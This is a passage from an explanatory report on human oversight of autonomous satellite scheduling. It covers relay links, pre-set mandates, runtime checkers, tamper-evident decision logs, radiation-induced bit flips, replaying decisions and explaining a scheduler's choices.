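
| Link | Contact | Gap | Mean wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ground contact | 10 min | 90 min | 41 min |
| Three or four stations | 15 min | 85 min | 36 min |
| One EDRS relay | 40 min | 60 min | 18 min |
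| NASA's relays | 95 min | 5 min | 8 seconds |

Several shorter gaps would reduce the waits further. The table assumes that somebody is on duty to answer and that the relay carries commands as well as images, which both relay systems do. ESA's *EDRS the space data highway* (2021) describes a sequence in which one relay passes on a command telling a satellite where to point and another brings the image back.

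Most imaging satellites can't use such a link yet. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing*, a 2025 paper on splitting image analysis between satellites and the ground, leaves out links between satellites because Earth-observation constellations had not widely adopted them. That is beginning to change. SatNews' *Kepler Communications’ next-generation optical data relay constellation launched* (2026) reports that the Canadian company Kepler launched its first ten operational relay satellites early in the year. Muon Space, an American satellite builder, plans to launch its first satellite with Starlink laser terminals in early 2027, according to Via Satellite (2025). Converge Digest reports that Muon expects the link to cut the delay of wildfire alerts from its FireSat satellites from 20 minutes to almost nothing, but the service has not started.

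The operator has to decide before launch whether to fit a relay terminal, because it cannot add one afterwards. A commercial relay also makes the operator's control depend on another company. If SpaceX's network carried the only link during a gap in ground contact, an outage on that network would leave the controller unable to veto the satellite's decisions.

### What people can decide once there is a link

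Even with a perfect link, software would still have to make some choices. A controller on the ground can't steer a satellite's reaction wheels from moment to moment. Dynamic Targeting has only about 74 seconds for each target. A person working through a relay might meet that limit once, but not all day.

Software can sometimes predict a problem early enough for an operator to decide what to do. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) describes a neural network that steered a CubeSat, apparently on the flight that the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced in July. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a commanded direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun moved closer to that direction, the network could no longer do both, and after about 1,250 seconds it turned the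 sensor away from the commanded direction to protect it. When the team applied its watchdog to the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. A controller with a link to the spacecraft would have had nearly six minutes to decide whether the observation was worth continuing.

The choice between the harbour, the wildfire and the ship can usually wait even longer, because the operator knows the satellite's path and most requests hours ahead. With a relay, the scheduler could propose its plan an hour before the pass, and a person could approve or change it. Ranking customers is therefore one of the easier decisions to return to people, and an operator who leaves it to software mainly saves on staff costs.

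The usual objection to a veto is that it becomes a formality when there are too many decisions to review. Starlink satellites, for example, make more than 1,100 avoidance manoeuvres a day. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 190 hours a day, the work of 24 controllers on eight-hour shifts. SpaceX could afford that. At the same rate of manoeuvres per satellite, Starmind would need around 2,300 controllers a day.

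But hiring the controllers might not help. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is wrong, that a careful controller catches half of the wrong ones, and that she also rejects one good proposal in 1,000 because it looks odd. Over 10,000 proposals she will veto about ten good ones and, on average, half a bad one. About 95% of her vetoes would be mistakes, and each mistake would leave a satellite in the path of something it ought to avoid. After a few months she would probably stop using the veto, and she would be right to, but she would then be a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for decisions she doesn't really control.

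The objection is convincing for large numbers of similar decisions with rare errors, but much weaker for a few unusual decisions. If a scheduler makes 2,000 choices a week and drops an emergency request in three of them, the operator can send those three to a controller and let the rest proceed without review. The controller then has time to review them, and her decision has a good chance of affecting the outcome.

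An operator can also find out before launch at what rate of decisions the controllers' veto stops working. Hobbs and colleagues recommend testing people together with the autonomous system, measuring their workload and how well they understand the situation, and designing how control passes between them and the software. The operator could slip wrong proposals into such a test and count how many the controllers catch at 10 decisions an hour, then at 50. If they catch almost none at 50, a licence that relies on their veto at that rate relies on a safeguard that barely works.

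### What pre-set authority has to contain

When people can't usefully review each decision, control depends on the limits they set beforehand. Eurasia Review argues that an authorisation should specify where the spacecraft may go, which kinds of action it may take, what it is for, which reserves it must protect, and which decisions need fresh approval, rather than just "continue unless someone objects". NASA's Perseverance rover already works within such limits. Its software may choose which rocks to examine, but only according to scientific objectives that the mission team has set.

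The reserved decisions should include those that are hard to undo, such as spending propellant, as in Swope's proposal for military commanders. The satellite also needs a safe action to take when it reaches a limit, and which action is safe depends on the situation. A rover can stop and wait for instructions, as Eurasia Review notes, but a capsule falling through the atmosphere can't. If an imaging satellite does nothing, its hardware is safe, but a ship in distress that it fails to image may be lost.

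A permission should also expire, because the circumstances that justified it change. An operator might allow images of a naval harbour in a quiet month and regret it in a crisis. If the permission lasts only 12 hours after the last contact, a satellite that stays out of contact will gradually lose its more sensitive powers.

When a satellite reconnects with the ground, it may receive a command that was sensible when a planner queued it but is now wrong, for example because the satellite has since used its battery or changed its plan. Eurasia Review therefore recommends that the satellite and ground control first compare what has happened and which permissions still hold. ECSS also requires a way to avoid or resolve conflicts between onboard decisions and commands scheduled from the ground.

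Deciding who can change the weights may be the hardest part to get right. ECSS requires that people can change the parameters of autonomous functions by command, without rewriting software. This is convenient, but it also means one person could decide in a few seconds which emergency the satellite ignores. For functions that could end a mission if triggered at the wrong time, the standard suggests two independent commands, one to arm and one to fire. Changing the weights won't destroy the satellite, so the standard wouldn't require this protection. An operator could still require two commands, each sent by a different person.

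### A mandate for the harbour, the wildfire and the ship

For the satellite in the example, the company could write a mandate like this before launch. The numbers are invented.

| Element | Provision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Observe places that customers or rescue services have requested, and no others |
| Regions | Anywhere the licence allows, except places on the current exclusion list |
| Order of service | Distress calls from listed rescue services first, then fires and floods, then everything else by score. An emergency keeps its priority only if the chance of a clear image is at least 0.2 |
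| Reserved decisions | Changing orbit, photographing the same military site twice in a day, using the last 30% of the battery |
| Expiry | Permission to observe military sites ends 12 hours after the last contact, and the weights expire after 90 days |
| Safe default | If the scheduler fails or its weights expire, serve emergencies in the order given and otherwise keep the solar panels towards the Sun |
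| Override | The duty controller alone can cancel any observation or switch the scheduler off. Only the operations director can switch it back on |
| Weights | Two named managers must approve each change. The software author and the model developer can't make one |

On the original pass, this satellite observes the ship and the wildfire and drops the harbour. The total score is 5.4, compared with 6.6 for the scheduler's own choice, so the company gives up 18% of the value it had assigned to the pass. The customer who ordered the harbour image doesn't get it, but the company could have warned that customer before they signed the contract.

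Writing the mandate also reveals choices that are hard to see in a formula. The earlier rule that every schedule must include the ship led the satellite to observe the harbour and drop the wildfire. A company that chose this rule with only shipwrecks in mind would have unintentionally put a naval harbour ahead of a fire.

The threshold of 0.2 is also awkward. Without it, a hopeless attempt to see a ship through thick cloud could displace a good view of a fire. But the threshold also restores some of the cloud model's influence over priorities, since a ship with a true chance of 0.25 of being visible loses its priority if the model estimates 0.15. Neither option is clearly right, and somebody has to be accountable for the choice.

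The purpose clause also has a drawback. If the satellite notices a fire that nobody has reported, it may not take a closer look. Eurasia Review warns that permissions can be so narrow that they defeat the mission, and suggests authorising certain kinds of initiative in advance. The company could treat any fire the satellite detects as a request, though doing the same for warships would be less wise.

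### Glass Box

A written mandate doesn't restrain a scheduler unless something on board enforces it. Glass Box, the design by Barma and colleagues, is a runtime checker for small satellites. A compact neural network proposes an action. Before any command reaches the hardware, Glass Box compares the proposal with the satellite's current condition, which it takes from running models of the orbit, power supply, temperature and radiation. It applies six rules:

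| Rule | The action passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power | At least 0.5 watts remain after all loads | Safe default |
| Temperature | The satellite is between −20 and 70 °C | Blocked |
| Collision risk | The chance of a collision stays below 1 in 10,000 | Blocked |
| Battery | The charge is at least 20% | Blocked |
| Radiation | The expected rate of memory errors is within a limit | Safe default |
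| Model confidence | The network's uncertainty is within a limit | Safe default |

If an action passes all six rules, Glass Box approves it and records it with an explanation score. If the action fails a less serious rule, Glass Box substitutes a safe default and queues a report for the ground. If it fails a serious one, Glass Box cancels the command and may put the satellite into safe mode. Seven further conditions apply over time. One requires anomaly reports to reach the ground within two orbits, here up to 192 minutes.

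The confidence rule needs some explanation. Glass Box runs the network 20 times with random parts switched off and measures the spread of the answers as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here *p* with subscript *c* is the average probability that the network gives to answer *c*. The limit in the paper's example is 0.55, which for a yes-or-no question corresponds to about 76% confidence. The rule can catch a network damaged by radiation, but it would miss one that is confidently wrong, such as a network that has learned to label smoke as cloud.

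In the paper's worked example, the satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow. Its panels produce 4.20 watts and its basic systems use 3.70. The network proposes to analyse an image for wildfires, which would use another 0.52 watts. The power rule requires a surplus of 0.5 watts, but the analysis would leave a shortfall of 0.02, so Glass Box postpones it by six minutes. Barma and colleagues say the satellite will be back in sunlight by then.

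This can't be right for an ordinary orbit. At 550 kilometres, a satellite usually spends about half an hour in shadow, so six minutes later it would be three minutes into the dark with no solar power. Read literally, every action would fail the power rule until sunrise. The checking mechanism may still be sound, but a rule that looks sensible can easily have consequences its designers didn't intend. Barma and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown Glass Box only in simulation and leave hardware measurements to later papers.

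Real flights have not yet filled this gap. Hobbs and colleagues leave the question of how well their guardrails perform to future work. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, a 2026 survey, describes a checker that kept a ground-based spacecraft simulator within a permitted line of sight. It adds that the checker's guarantee depends on the assumed dynamics, bounded disturbances and a verified backup.

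A checker can also fail together with the software it checks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that this can happen when a filter uses the same corrupted camera images or maps as the planner. ECSS requires failure detection to be independent of normal control, for instance by using different sensors. Such independence would be difficult to achieve for the company's mandate, because a checker enforcing the 0.2 threshold would probably rely on the same cloud forecast as the scheduler.

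### Who gets observed and who gets served

None of the six rules in Glass Box concerns who is observed or served. On the pass with three requests, the scheduler proposes to photograph the harbour and then the wildfire. If the battery is charged and nothing else is nearby, both proposals pass every rule. Glass Box does not check the omission of the ship, because it tests only the actions the network proposes. For the same reason, a rule that blocks dangerous manoeuvres does not help when a satellite should move to avoid a collision but stays where it is.

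To catch an omission, a checker has to examine the whole schedule. It could reject any schedule that leaves out a distress call the satellite can serve, and substitute the mandate's order of service. This is a modest technical change. Barma and colleagues calculate that checking time grows in proportion to the number of rules and doesn't depend on model size, so a seventh rule would add about a sixth to the time spent on rules. There is also a precedent in autonomous driving, where *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a command would take a car into a restricted region or leave it unable to complete its route, as well as whether the car might hit something.

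Many political limits can become rules of this sort if the satellite has the data to apply them. It can stay out of an exclusion zone, keep a minimum distance from foreign satellites, limit image detail to what the law allows, and take images only of places that someone has requested. If Qimingxing 1 had followed the last of these rules, it would not have selected Patna without a request.

Other limits are worded as rules but depend on a learned model. "Do not report warships" requires software that can tell a warship from a ferry. If the software recognises 80% of warships, one in five will still appear in the reports. Such a limit reduces risk, but the operator should not promise a government that it will always hold.

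"Do not provoke a neighbouring state" can't be written as a rule. Whether an image of a harbour is provocative depends on what happened there last week, who the customer is and what the neighbour already suspects. Even the distress rule needs some judgement, because someone could file a false distress call to keep the satellite away from the harbour. The mandate therefore accepts calls only from listed rescue services, but they can also be deceived.

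When tension rises in a region, an official or manager on the ground can still decide that it has become sensitive, and the operator can add it to the satellite's exclusion list at the next contact. The satellite then only has to check locations against that list. A relay could deliver the change within seconds, but someone would still have to notice the problem before the satellite passed over the region.

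## Logging

To check whether a satellite stayed within the company's mandate, the operator needs a decision log of the information the system had, the options available to it, the option it selected and the authority it acted under. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs only from high-risk systems, and most satellite schedulers probably aren't high-risk, so operators will often have to decide for themselves what to record. They have to decide before the satellite starts making choices, because investigators can't recover details it wasn't programmed to save.

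### One entry for the dropped ship

In the original example, the scheduler chose the harbour and the wildfire and left out the ship in distress. To explain that choice, the company would need a log entry like the one below. The weights and chances come from the example, and the other values are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 3,112, on 14 March at 09:42:10 UTC |
| Inputs | Three requests (harbour, wildfire, ship in distress), forward cloud image with fingerprint 7c1e…, battery at 74% |
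| Software | Scheduler 4.2, cloud model 2.7 with checksum b90d…, last verified at 09:41:55 |
| Options | Harbour 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, wildfire 5 × 0.6 = 3.0, ship 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Limit | Time for two observations |
| Weights | Set 12, approved by the planner on 3 January |
| Authority | May choose among all listed requests, with no special rule for distress calls |
| Action | Observe the harbour, then the wildfire |
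| Override | None received, no link between 09:05 and 10:31 |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint e4a2… |

Operators are most likely to leave out the list of options. Without it, the log would show two successful observations and no sign of a problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents record rejected plans as well as inputs, parameters and outputs. But the log doesn't need to list every combination. With 200 requests there are 19,900 possible pairs, and an investigator can work out the total for any pair from the 200 individual scores.

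The times in the override field protect the duty controller. "None received" on its own might suggest that she saw the plan and accepted it, when in fact she had no link and couldn't object.

The weights recorded in the log need to be backed up by records on the ground. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of a matching approval. The click therefore doesn't show that anyone gave the approval the firm's policy requires. The satellite company should likewise keep its own record of the exact weights the planner approved, so that an investigator can compare them with the weights on the satellite.

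A single score cannot replace these details. In Glass Box, Barma and colleagues give each approved action an explanation score by adding up the weights of the rules it passed. Because the weights sum to 1 and an approved action has passed every rule, the score is always exactly 1, whether the battery is full or barely above its limit. The design also sends down the value behind each rule, from which an investigator could learn much more.

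### Existing standards and flights

The European operability standard from ECSS already requires satellites to report the actions of their autonomous functions if those actions change the satellite's configuration or require the ground to step in. An anomaly report must include the time and the input data. Controllers must be able to read any parameter that an autonomous function uses and find out which software version is running. If a processor restarts, its software must save data for the investigation and send it down in what engineers call a death report.

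These rules mostly deal with faults, and nothing failed when the scheduler dropped the ship. ECSS does not appear to require a record of rejected options or their scores. Controllers could read the ship's priority weight and chance of success only while the satellite still had them in memory. An operator who wants these values to be available two days later has to add a decision log to what the standard requires.

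Of the flights described earlier, the US Air Force test came closest to recording choices the satellite didn't make, because its safety software ran in shadow mode. SpaceX's reports to the FCC summarise failed avoidance manoeuvres but don't record each decision.

A useful explanation can be very short. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that detects anomalies in data from the four reaction wheels that turn a European Earth-observation satellite. When the network detects an anomaly, a second program condenses the network's internal activity into a few scores that indicate the type of anomaly, such as a spike or a sudden step, and which wheel it probably came from. The team tested this on the ground by adding artificial faults to real data. A cloud model could attach a similar note to its forecast,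 for instance indicating which part of the scene it took for cloud.

### What to keep of the images

Log entries take little space, but the images behind them take a lot. This example assumes that a satellite makes 5,000 decisions a day, each with a 2 kB log entry and based on a 500 MB image. It also assumes 50 kB thumbnails and a downlink of 100 megabits per second.

| What the satellite keeps | Storage per day | Time to send down |
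|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 10 MB | 0.8 seconds |
| A thumbnail for every decision | 250 MB | 20 seconds |
| Full images for a flagged 1% | 25 GB | 33 minutes |
| Full images for every decision | 2.5 TB | 56 hours |

The operator cannot keep every image, because sending down one day's data would take more than two days of continuous contact. Even the flagged 1% would fill more than three ten-minute contacts, which the operator would rather use for images that customers have paid for. The satellite could instead store the flagged images for 30 days, which would take 750 GB, and send down only those that somebody requests. A long retention period is useful because an operator may not hear about a lost ship until days after the pass.

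Flagging 1% of 5,000 daily decisions gives the operator 50 flags a day. The first should go to decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as dropping an emergency request, photographing a military site or proposing an action that the runtime checker blocks. Close calls should come next. The decision about the ship meets both criteria. It was close because a 0.5 chance of success, instead of 0.4, would have tied the ship with the wildfire. A few flags assigned at random would show how the software handles ordinary passes, although they would seldom catch a rare mistake.

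In the ship's case, the useful evidence to keep is the forward image from which the cloud model estimated the 0.4, because the satellite never took a picture of the ship.

The software that makes a mistake may also control whether it gets flagged. If the cloud model labels smoke as cloud with high confidence, the scene looks routine and the satellite deletes the image. An operator can reduce this risk by also flagging scenes by location, for example wherever another satellite has reported a fire. Thumbnails also help, although a 50 kB thumbnail might show a large smoke plume but not a lifeboat.

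Once the satellite has deleted an image, people can use the fingerprint in the log to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but they cannot reconstruct the image from the fingerprint. The satellite should therefore also log the deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, erases stored contents after a set period, logs the erasure and keeps the fingerprints so that people can still check the rest of the record. On a satellite, such an entry would at least show whether the deletion was routine or somebody had ordered it.

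### Hash chains

An operator facing a claim for compensation has a reason to edit the log. A hash chain makes later edits visible by including in each entry a fingerprint of the one before. If *eₙ* is the content of entry number *n*, its fingerprint is

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\, n,\, e_n)$$

Here *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes and gives a completely different result if a single character changes. If someone at the company changes the ship's chance of success in entry 3,112 from 0.4 to 0.2 to make dropping it look more reasonable, the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 3,113.

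*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a chain on ten-entry logs. The testers changed, deleted, reordered and forged entries in 500 trials, and the check caught every attempt. But this chain computed its fingerprints with a secret key that the simulated attacker didn't have. A satellite's operator may well have the key, and could then alter one entry and recompute all the later fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* notes that such a rewrite can be detected only if someone elsewhere holds a copy of the latest fingerprint.

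Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, states that its check accepts a shortened log, or even an empty one, because the remaining entries still match each other. After a satellite collision, the missing entries would be the ones investigators most want to see.

A fingerprint held by another party solves both problems. If a regulator has the fingerprint of entry 5,000, the operator can't present a log that ends at 4,990 or a rewritten version of the first 5,000 entries. The regulator needs only 32 bytes from each contact and doesn't have to see any customer's requests.

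### False and missing entries

An intact hash chain doesn't prove that a satellite's log entries were true when written, or that the log is complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a program that runs an AI coding agent and records what the agent does. They added a hash chain to the program's log and then made the program write false records. The chain passed its check in all 28 test runs. In 14 of them the program left out the AI model's reply, and in the other 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced.

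Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. Another widely used program in the same study rejected some of the model's replies because of their format, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs, and the records still looked complete. A satellite could fail in the same way if its software rejected a badly formatted distress call before the scheduler ranked the requests. The log would list only the harbour and wildfire requests, with no sign of a third.

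Dai and colleagues found that keeping a second record outside a program makes errors in the program's own log detectable. They separately logged the messages between the program and the AI model, then compared the two records. In one set of tests, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests used coding agents, so they don't show how well the method would work on a satellite.

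Several people and systems could supply a second record to compare with a satellite's log. The rescue service can keep a receipt for each distress call, and a receipt with no matching log entry would reveal a missing call. The computer that controls the satellite's orientation records where it pointed, which would reveal an observation missing from the log. Outside radars record changes of orbit, and the operator can't edit those records.

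A second computer helps more against faults than against dishonesty if the same operator controls both computers. Shared satellites have an advantage if a customer's software chooses the targets and the host's computer turns the spacecraft, because two companies with different interests then each hold part of the evidence.

None of these records would confirm that 0.4 was a fair estimate of the chance of clear sky. The estimate came only from the cloud model. Anyone checking it by rerunning the software would need the image and the exact model, so the operator has to keep both.

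### Radiation and the model's checksum

The exact model may not be the one the operator sent up. Charged particles in space can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call an upset. Barma and colleagues assume 0.00001 upsets per bit per day at an altitude of 550 kilometres and allow for a model of up to 512 KB. Without error correction, such a model would suffer

$$512 \times 1024 \times 8 \times 0.00001 \approx 42 \text{ bit flips per day}$$

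This is probably far too high for many satellites. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate 20,000 times lower for low orbit. The type of memory explains some of the difference, and orbit and solar activity also affect the rate. The table applies the rates cited in that paper to the same 512 KB model.

| Conditions | Upsets per bit per day | Flips in the model |
|---|---|---|
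| Low orbit, Barma and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ | 42 a day |
| Low orbit, Tedeschi and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One in about 16 months |
| Geostationary orbit, quiet Sun | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | One in about 51 days |
| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | Up to 10⁻² | Up to 42,000 a day |

Larger models are likely to have more bit flips. Even at the lower rate for low orbit, a 4 GB model without error correction would have about 16 a day.

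The effect of a bit flip depends on where it happens. If the satellite stores a weight of 3 as an eight-bit number, flipping the last bit turns it into 2, which hardly matters, but flipping the first turns it into −125. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) emulated a real satellite's memory and flipped the bits of an image-recognition model one at a time. Flipping a single critical bit could make the model miss or misidentify an object.

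Many bit flips do no harm because they hit memory that the network isn't using. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports 492 flips in the weight memory of a neural-network chip under a neutron beam. The network used about 4% of that memory, so an error in the part in use would have occurred only about every 20 minutes, compared with every 46 seconds for the whole memory.

A checksum, a short value computed from the model's weights, lets the operator confirm that the satellite used the right version and that its weights were intact. The satellite should check the weights just before any important decision and log the time, as in the sample entry, because a single check after upload can't detect later changes. Even a check once per 96-minute orbit would be too infrequent. At Barma and colleagues' rate, a flip occurs every 34 minutes on average, so nearly three would go undetected until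 the next check. If a check fails, the satellite can reload a protected copy and mark every decision since the last successful check as doubtful.

A network that learns in orbit, like the cloud detector on SpIRIT, needs a new checksum after each intended change to its weights, and one that repairs itself probably does too. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct damaged weights from the undamaged ones without storing spare copies. A reconstructed weight may be close enough to the original for the network to work, but not identical. The old checksum would then no longer match, and without a record of the repair, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the network was broken.

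Radiation can also disturb a calculation without changing the stored weights. The checksum would then match, but rerunning the model on the ground would give a different answer. Tedeschi and colleagues designed a chip that can do each calculation twice and compare the results. In simulated tests, this cut faulty runs by 96% but reduced the chip's throughput by 48%. An operator might use the slower mode only for manoeuvres and emergency requests, and should log which mode the chip was in.

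### Sending the log down

A satellite that makes 5,000 decisions a day makes about 300 during an 86-minute contact gap. The log entries for those decisions take up 600 kB, which the satellite can send down in a fraction of a second at the assumed speed, so limited bandwidth is a poor reason to keep the log on board.

ECSS requires that a satellite be able to send down, on every pass, all the engineering telemetry it has stored since the previous pass. Ground control must be able to check that nothing is missing. The stored data must also survive a switch to safe mode, but not necessarily a complete loss of power. Operators should make sure that the decision log counts as engineering telemetry, because if the scheduler runs on a payload computer, its log might count as payload data and miss some of this protection.

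Because a contact can end early, the satellite should send the latest fingerprint first, then flagged entries, the rest of the log, and any images. The fingerprint is 32 bytes and commits the operator to every entry so far. If the satellite breaks up before the next contact, the entries recorded since the last one are lost, so an operator with a relay should use it to send flagged entries immediately.

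The Space Review's proposal for military spacecraft, "deferred accountability", would help commanders find out what happened while a spacecraft was out of contact. It would do little to convince a foreign government, because only members of the armed force under suspicion would read the log.

A commercial operator has good reasons not to publish its log, because it shows what each customer wanted to observe. The operator could keep the full version, give an encrypted copy to an independent custodian and send only the fingerprints to its regulator. An operator who receives the log first could still alter it before passing on a fingerprint. If the operator rents antennas from a ground-station company, that company could record the fingerprint as the signal comes in.

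### Flight recorders

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on tamper-evident logs for AI agents, takes its name from the recorders on aircraft. The comparison has limits, but a satellite's log should work like an aircraft's recorder in two ways. The recorder runs throughout the flight, not just when something seems wrong, and official investigators can use it after a crash without relying on the airline's account.

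An aircraft's recorder has a strong casing because investigators expect to recover it from the wreckage. A satellite usually burns up or stays in orbit, so its log is useful only if it reaches the ground. Investigators also know when an aircraft has crashed and which recording they need. People may not know that a satellite passed over a sinking ship, so someone has to examine its log even when no accident prompts them to.

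Aircraft recorders capture the pilots' voices, and pilots often discuss what they might do before they do it. A scheduler leaves no evidence of the options it rejected unless engineers program it to record them.

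## Auditability

A decision log is the operator's own account of what its satellite did. Auditability means that someone other than the operator can establish what the satellite decided, why, and whether it had permission. In the case of the dropped ship, an auditor could replay the decision by running the same software on the same data on the ground, ask for an explanation of the choice, or check thousands of decisions for a pattern. A replay might confirm that the scheduler dropped the ship exactly as the log describes, while the check across many decisions shows that it drops nearly every distress call from the same coast.

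### Replaying one decision

The auditor needs the forward cloud image, the requests and their weights, the satellite's condition at the time, and the exact software. They load these onto a copy or simulation of the satellite's computer on the ground. If the cloud model again gives a 0.4 chance of a clear view of the ship and the scheduler again picks the harbour and the wildfire, the log entry is at least consistent with those inputs. An operator could still pass the audit by substituting a cloudier image, unless someone outside the company already holds a cryptographic fingerprint of the original.

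Several things can prevent a replay:

| Problem | What the auditor finds | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite deleted the cloud image | The scheduler runs from the logged 0.4, but nobody can check the 0.4 | Keeping images for important decisions |
| The model learned in orbit | The version on file gives a different chance | A copy of every version |
| Radiation corrupted the weights | No clean version gives the logged answer | The damaged weights |
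| The software used random numbers | The answer varies from run to run | The seed that generated them |

An auditor can learn from a failed checksum that the weights were damaged, but not how. Reproducing the decision requires the damaged weights, so the satellite should save them before overwriting them with a clean copy. At 100 megabits per second, a 512 KB model takes 0.04 seconds to send down, but a 4 GB model takes over five minutes, about half a typical contact. Engineers could divide a large model into blocks, each with its own checksum, and send down only the blocks that fail.

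The confidence rule in Glass Box relies on switching off random parts of the network, so an auditor would need the random seed to reproduce its result exactly. Without the seed, the result would differ slightly and could fall on the other side of the limit.

Even with all the right files, two computers may not produce identical numbers, because they round after each step and may do the steps in a different order. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reports tests on Raspberry Pi boards in which the network and chip stayed the same and only the software library that did the arithmetic changed. The numerical output changed for all 1,000 test images, but the predicted label never did. On average, about 15 of the 23 bits that hold a number's fractional part still matched. For a cloud model's answer of 0.4, the difference would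 be less than 0.00001, which could change the schedule only if two options were almost tied. But an auditor who compared fingerprints of the outputs would find a mismatch every time, and might wrongly accuse the operator of changing something.

The problem disappeared when they converted the network to eight-bit integers. Integers add up to the same total in any order, and the outputs matched byte for byte on all four boards. Two larger networks, tested on 500 images each, also gave identical outputs on two types of chip. Some Intel-type processors are an exception because they cap large intermediate sums. The researchers didn't test flight computers, but the result suggests that operators can make replay much easier by choosing an integer model.

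They also found that one library let them select a particular way of doing the arithmetic and then silently used another. A satellite should therefore log what actually ran, not what its engineers selected. The model file can't supply this information because the standard format, ONNX, does not specify the order of operations (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

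Exact replay is harder still for large models on graphics processors. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a correct computation may not match bit for bit when an auditor repeats it, and that forcing a match often makes the hardware much slower. According to *DiFR* (2025), an auditor can demand an exact match if the model, software and device are the same, but must otherwise allow some statistical tolerance. In vision-language models like the one in NAVI-Orbital, a tiny difference in the computation can change one word of a report and then every word after it.

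In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced the output of language models exactly by imitating several NVIDIA processors in software, without needing the same hardware. The auditor has to know how the original software was set up, and the method doesn't work with some operations. Where it does work, the rounding errors are evidence of which software and hardware produced the answer. The method could also help if a satellite is still operating after spare flight computers have run out.

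Some mismatches between log and replay will remain unexplained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists six obstacles to exact replay even when the model and inputs are fixed, including hardware error. If the log gives the ship a chance of 0.4 and every replay gives 0.6, radiation may have disturbed the original calculation, or somebody may have falsified the entry. A single mismatch isn't enough to tell which. If 20 such mismatches all made the operator look better, radiation would be an unlikely explanation.

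### Explaining the choice

A replay can confirm that the ship scored 2.4, but the rescue service may still not know what that score means. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that explains a scheduler's behaviour to the people who plan the Perseverance rover's activities. According to the paper, users can usually see which rule is missing when a scheduler puts an activity in the wrong place, but the cause is harder to find when it leaves an activity out.

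*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) explains why a satellite rejected a request by forcing the request into the schedule and solving the scheduling problem again. If no schedule can include the request, the method removes constraints one at a time until it has the smallest set that together rule the request out. If some schedule can include it, the method reports what the request would displace and how much value would be lost. It can also look for the smallest change that would get the request accepted.

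For the ship, the answer would be: "Including the ship would have displaced the wildfire and reduced the total from 6.6 to 6.0. A weight above 7.5 would have changed the result." The rescue service can check this with a calculator and trace the result to a decision that a person made.

Khan compared his method with a separate program that looked at finished schedules and suggested plausible reasons. On his test case, that program named a wrong cause 29% of the time. For example, it might list full storage as the cause when the satellite actually had no later chance to send the image down. Freeing up storage would then change nothing. The program also never reported the full combination when several constraints had together blocked a request. Khan's own explanations passed every check, but the checks only tested whether they were true of the scheduling model, not whether 0.4 was a fair estimate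 of the chance of clear sky. His method also needs a planner that solves an explicit problem. With a learned planner, it could show what the best schedule would have been, but not why the network chose a different one.

Explaining the 0.4 requires looking inside a neural network. A study of reaction wheels by Capelli and colleagues shows how far this is possible. Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it on about 850,000 short stretches of normal telemetry from 16 sensor channels, four for each wheel. Because it was trained only on normal data, it reconstructs unusual data badly, and a large error raises an alarm. They set the threshold so that fewer than one in 1,000 normal stretches would raise an alarm.

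When an alarm goes off, their method takes the layer that produces the compressed version and reduces the information passing through it to 50 numbers. It then estimates which of 50 clusters of earlier examples the numbers belong to. If *dⱼ* is the probability that the alarm belongs to cluster *j*, and *Uᵢⱼ* is the share of earlier examples in that cluster with fault *i*, the score for fault *i* is

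$$p_i = \sum_j U_{ij}\, d_j$$

In plain words, an explanation of this kind might be "this alarm resembles earlier ones, and most of those were sudden steps".

The team corrupted normal data with five artificial faults: noise, a constant offset, a single spike, a sudden step and a change in the signal's spectrum. The network detected them almost perfectly, but the explanations were less reliable. When the fault affected every channel, the method distinguished most types, although it partly confused the change in spectrum with noise and steps. When the fault affected one wheel, it also tended to confuse offsets with steps. It located spikes and noise well on all four wheels, but for the other faults it was strongly biased towards the first wheel, even when another was faulty. On the one real anomaly the team tested, the explanation indicated an offset or a step, which agreed with the telemetry.

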